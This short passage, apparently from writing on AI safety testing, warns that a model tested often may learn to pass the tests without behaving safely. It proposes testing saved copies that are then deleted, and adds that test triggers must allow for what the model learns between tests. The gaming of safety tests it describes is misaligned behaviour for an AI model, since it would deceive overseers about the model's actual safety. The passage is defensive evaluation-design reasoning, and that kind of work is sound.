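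The model could also learn from frequent tests how to pass them instead of how to behave safely. A developer could avoid this by regularly saving a copy of the model, testing the copy and then deleting it, so that the live model never learns from the test. The result would apply only to the model as it was when copied, so the trigger would still need to allow for what the model might learn before the next test.
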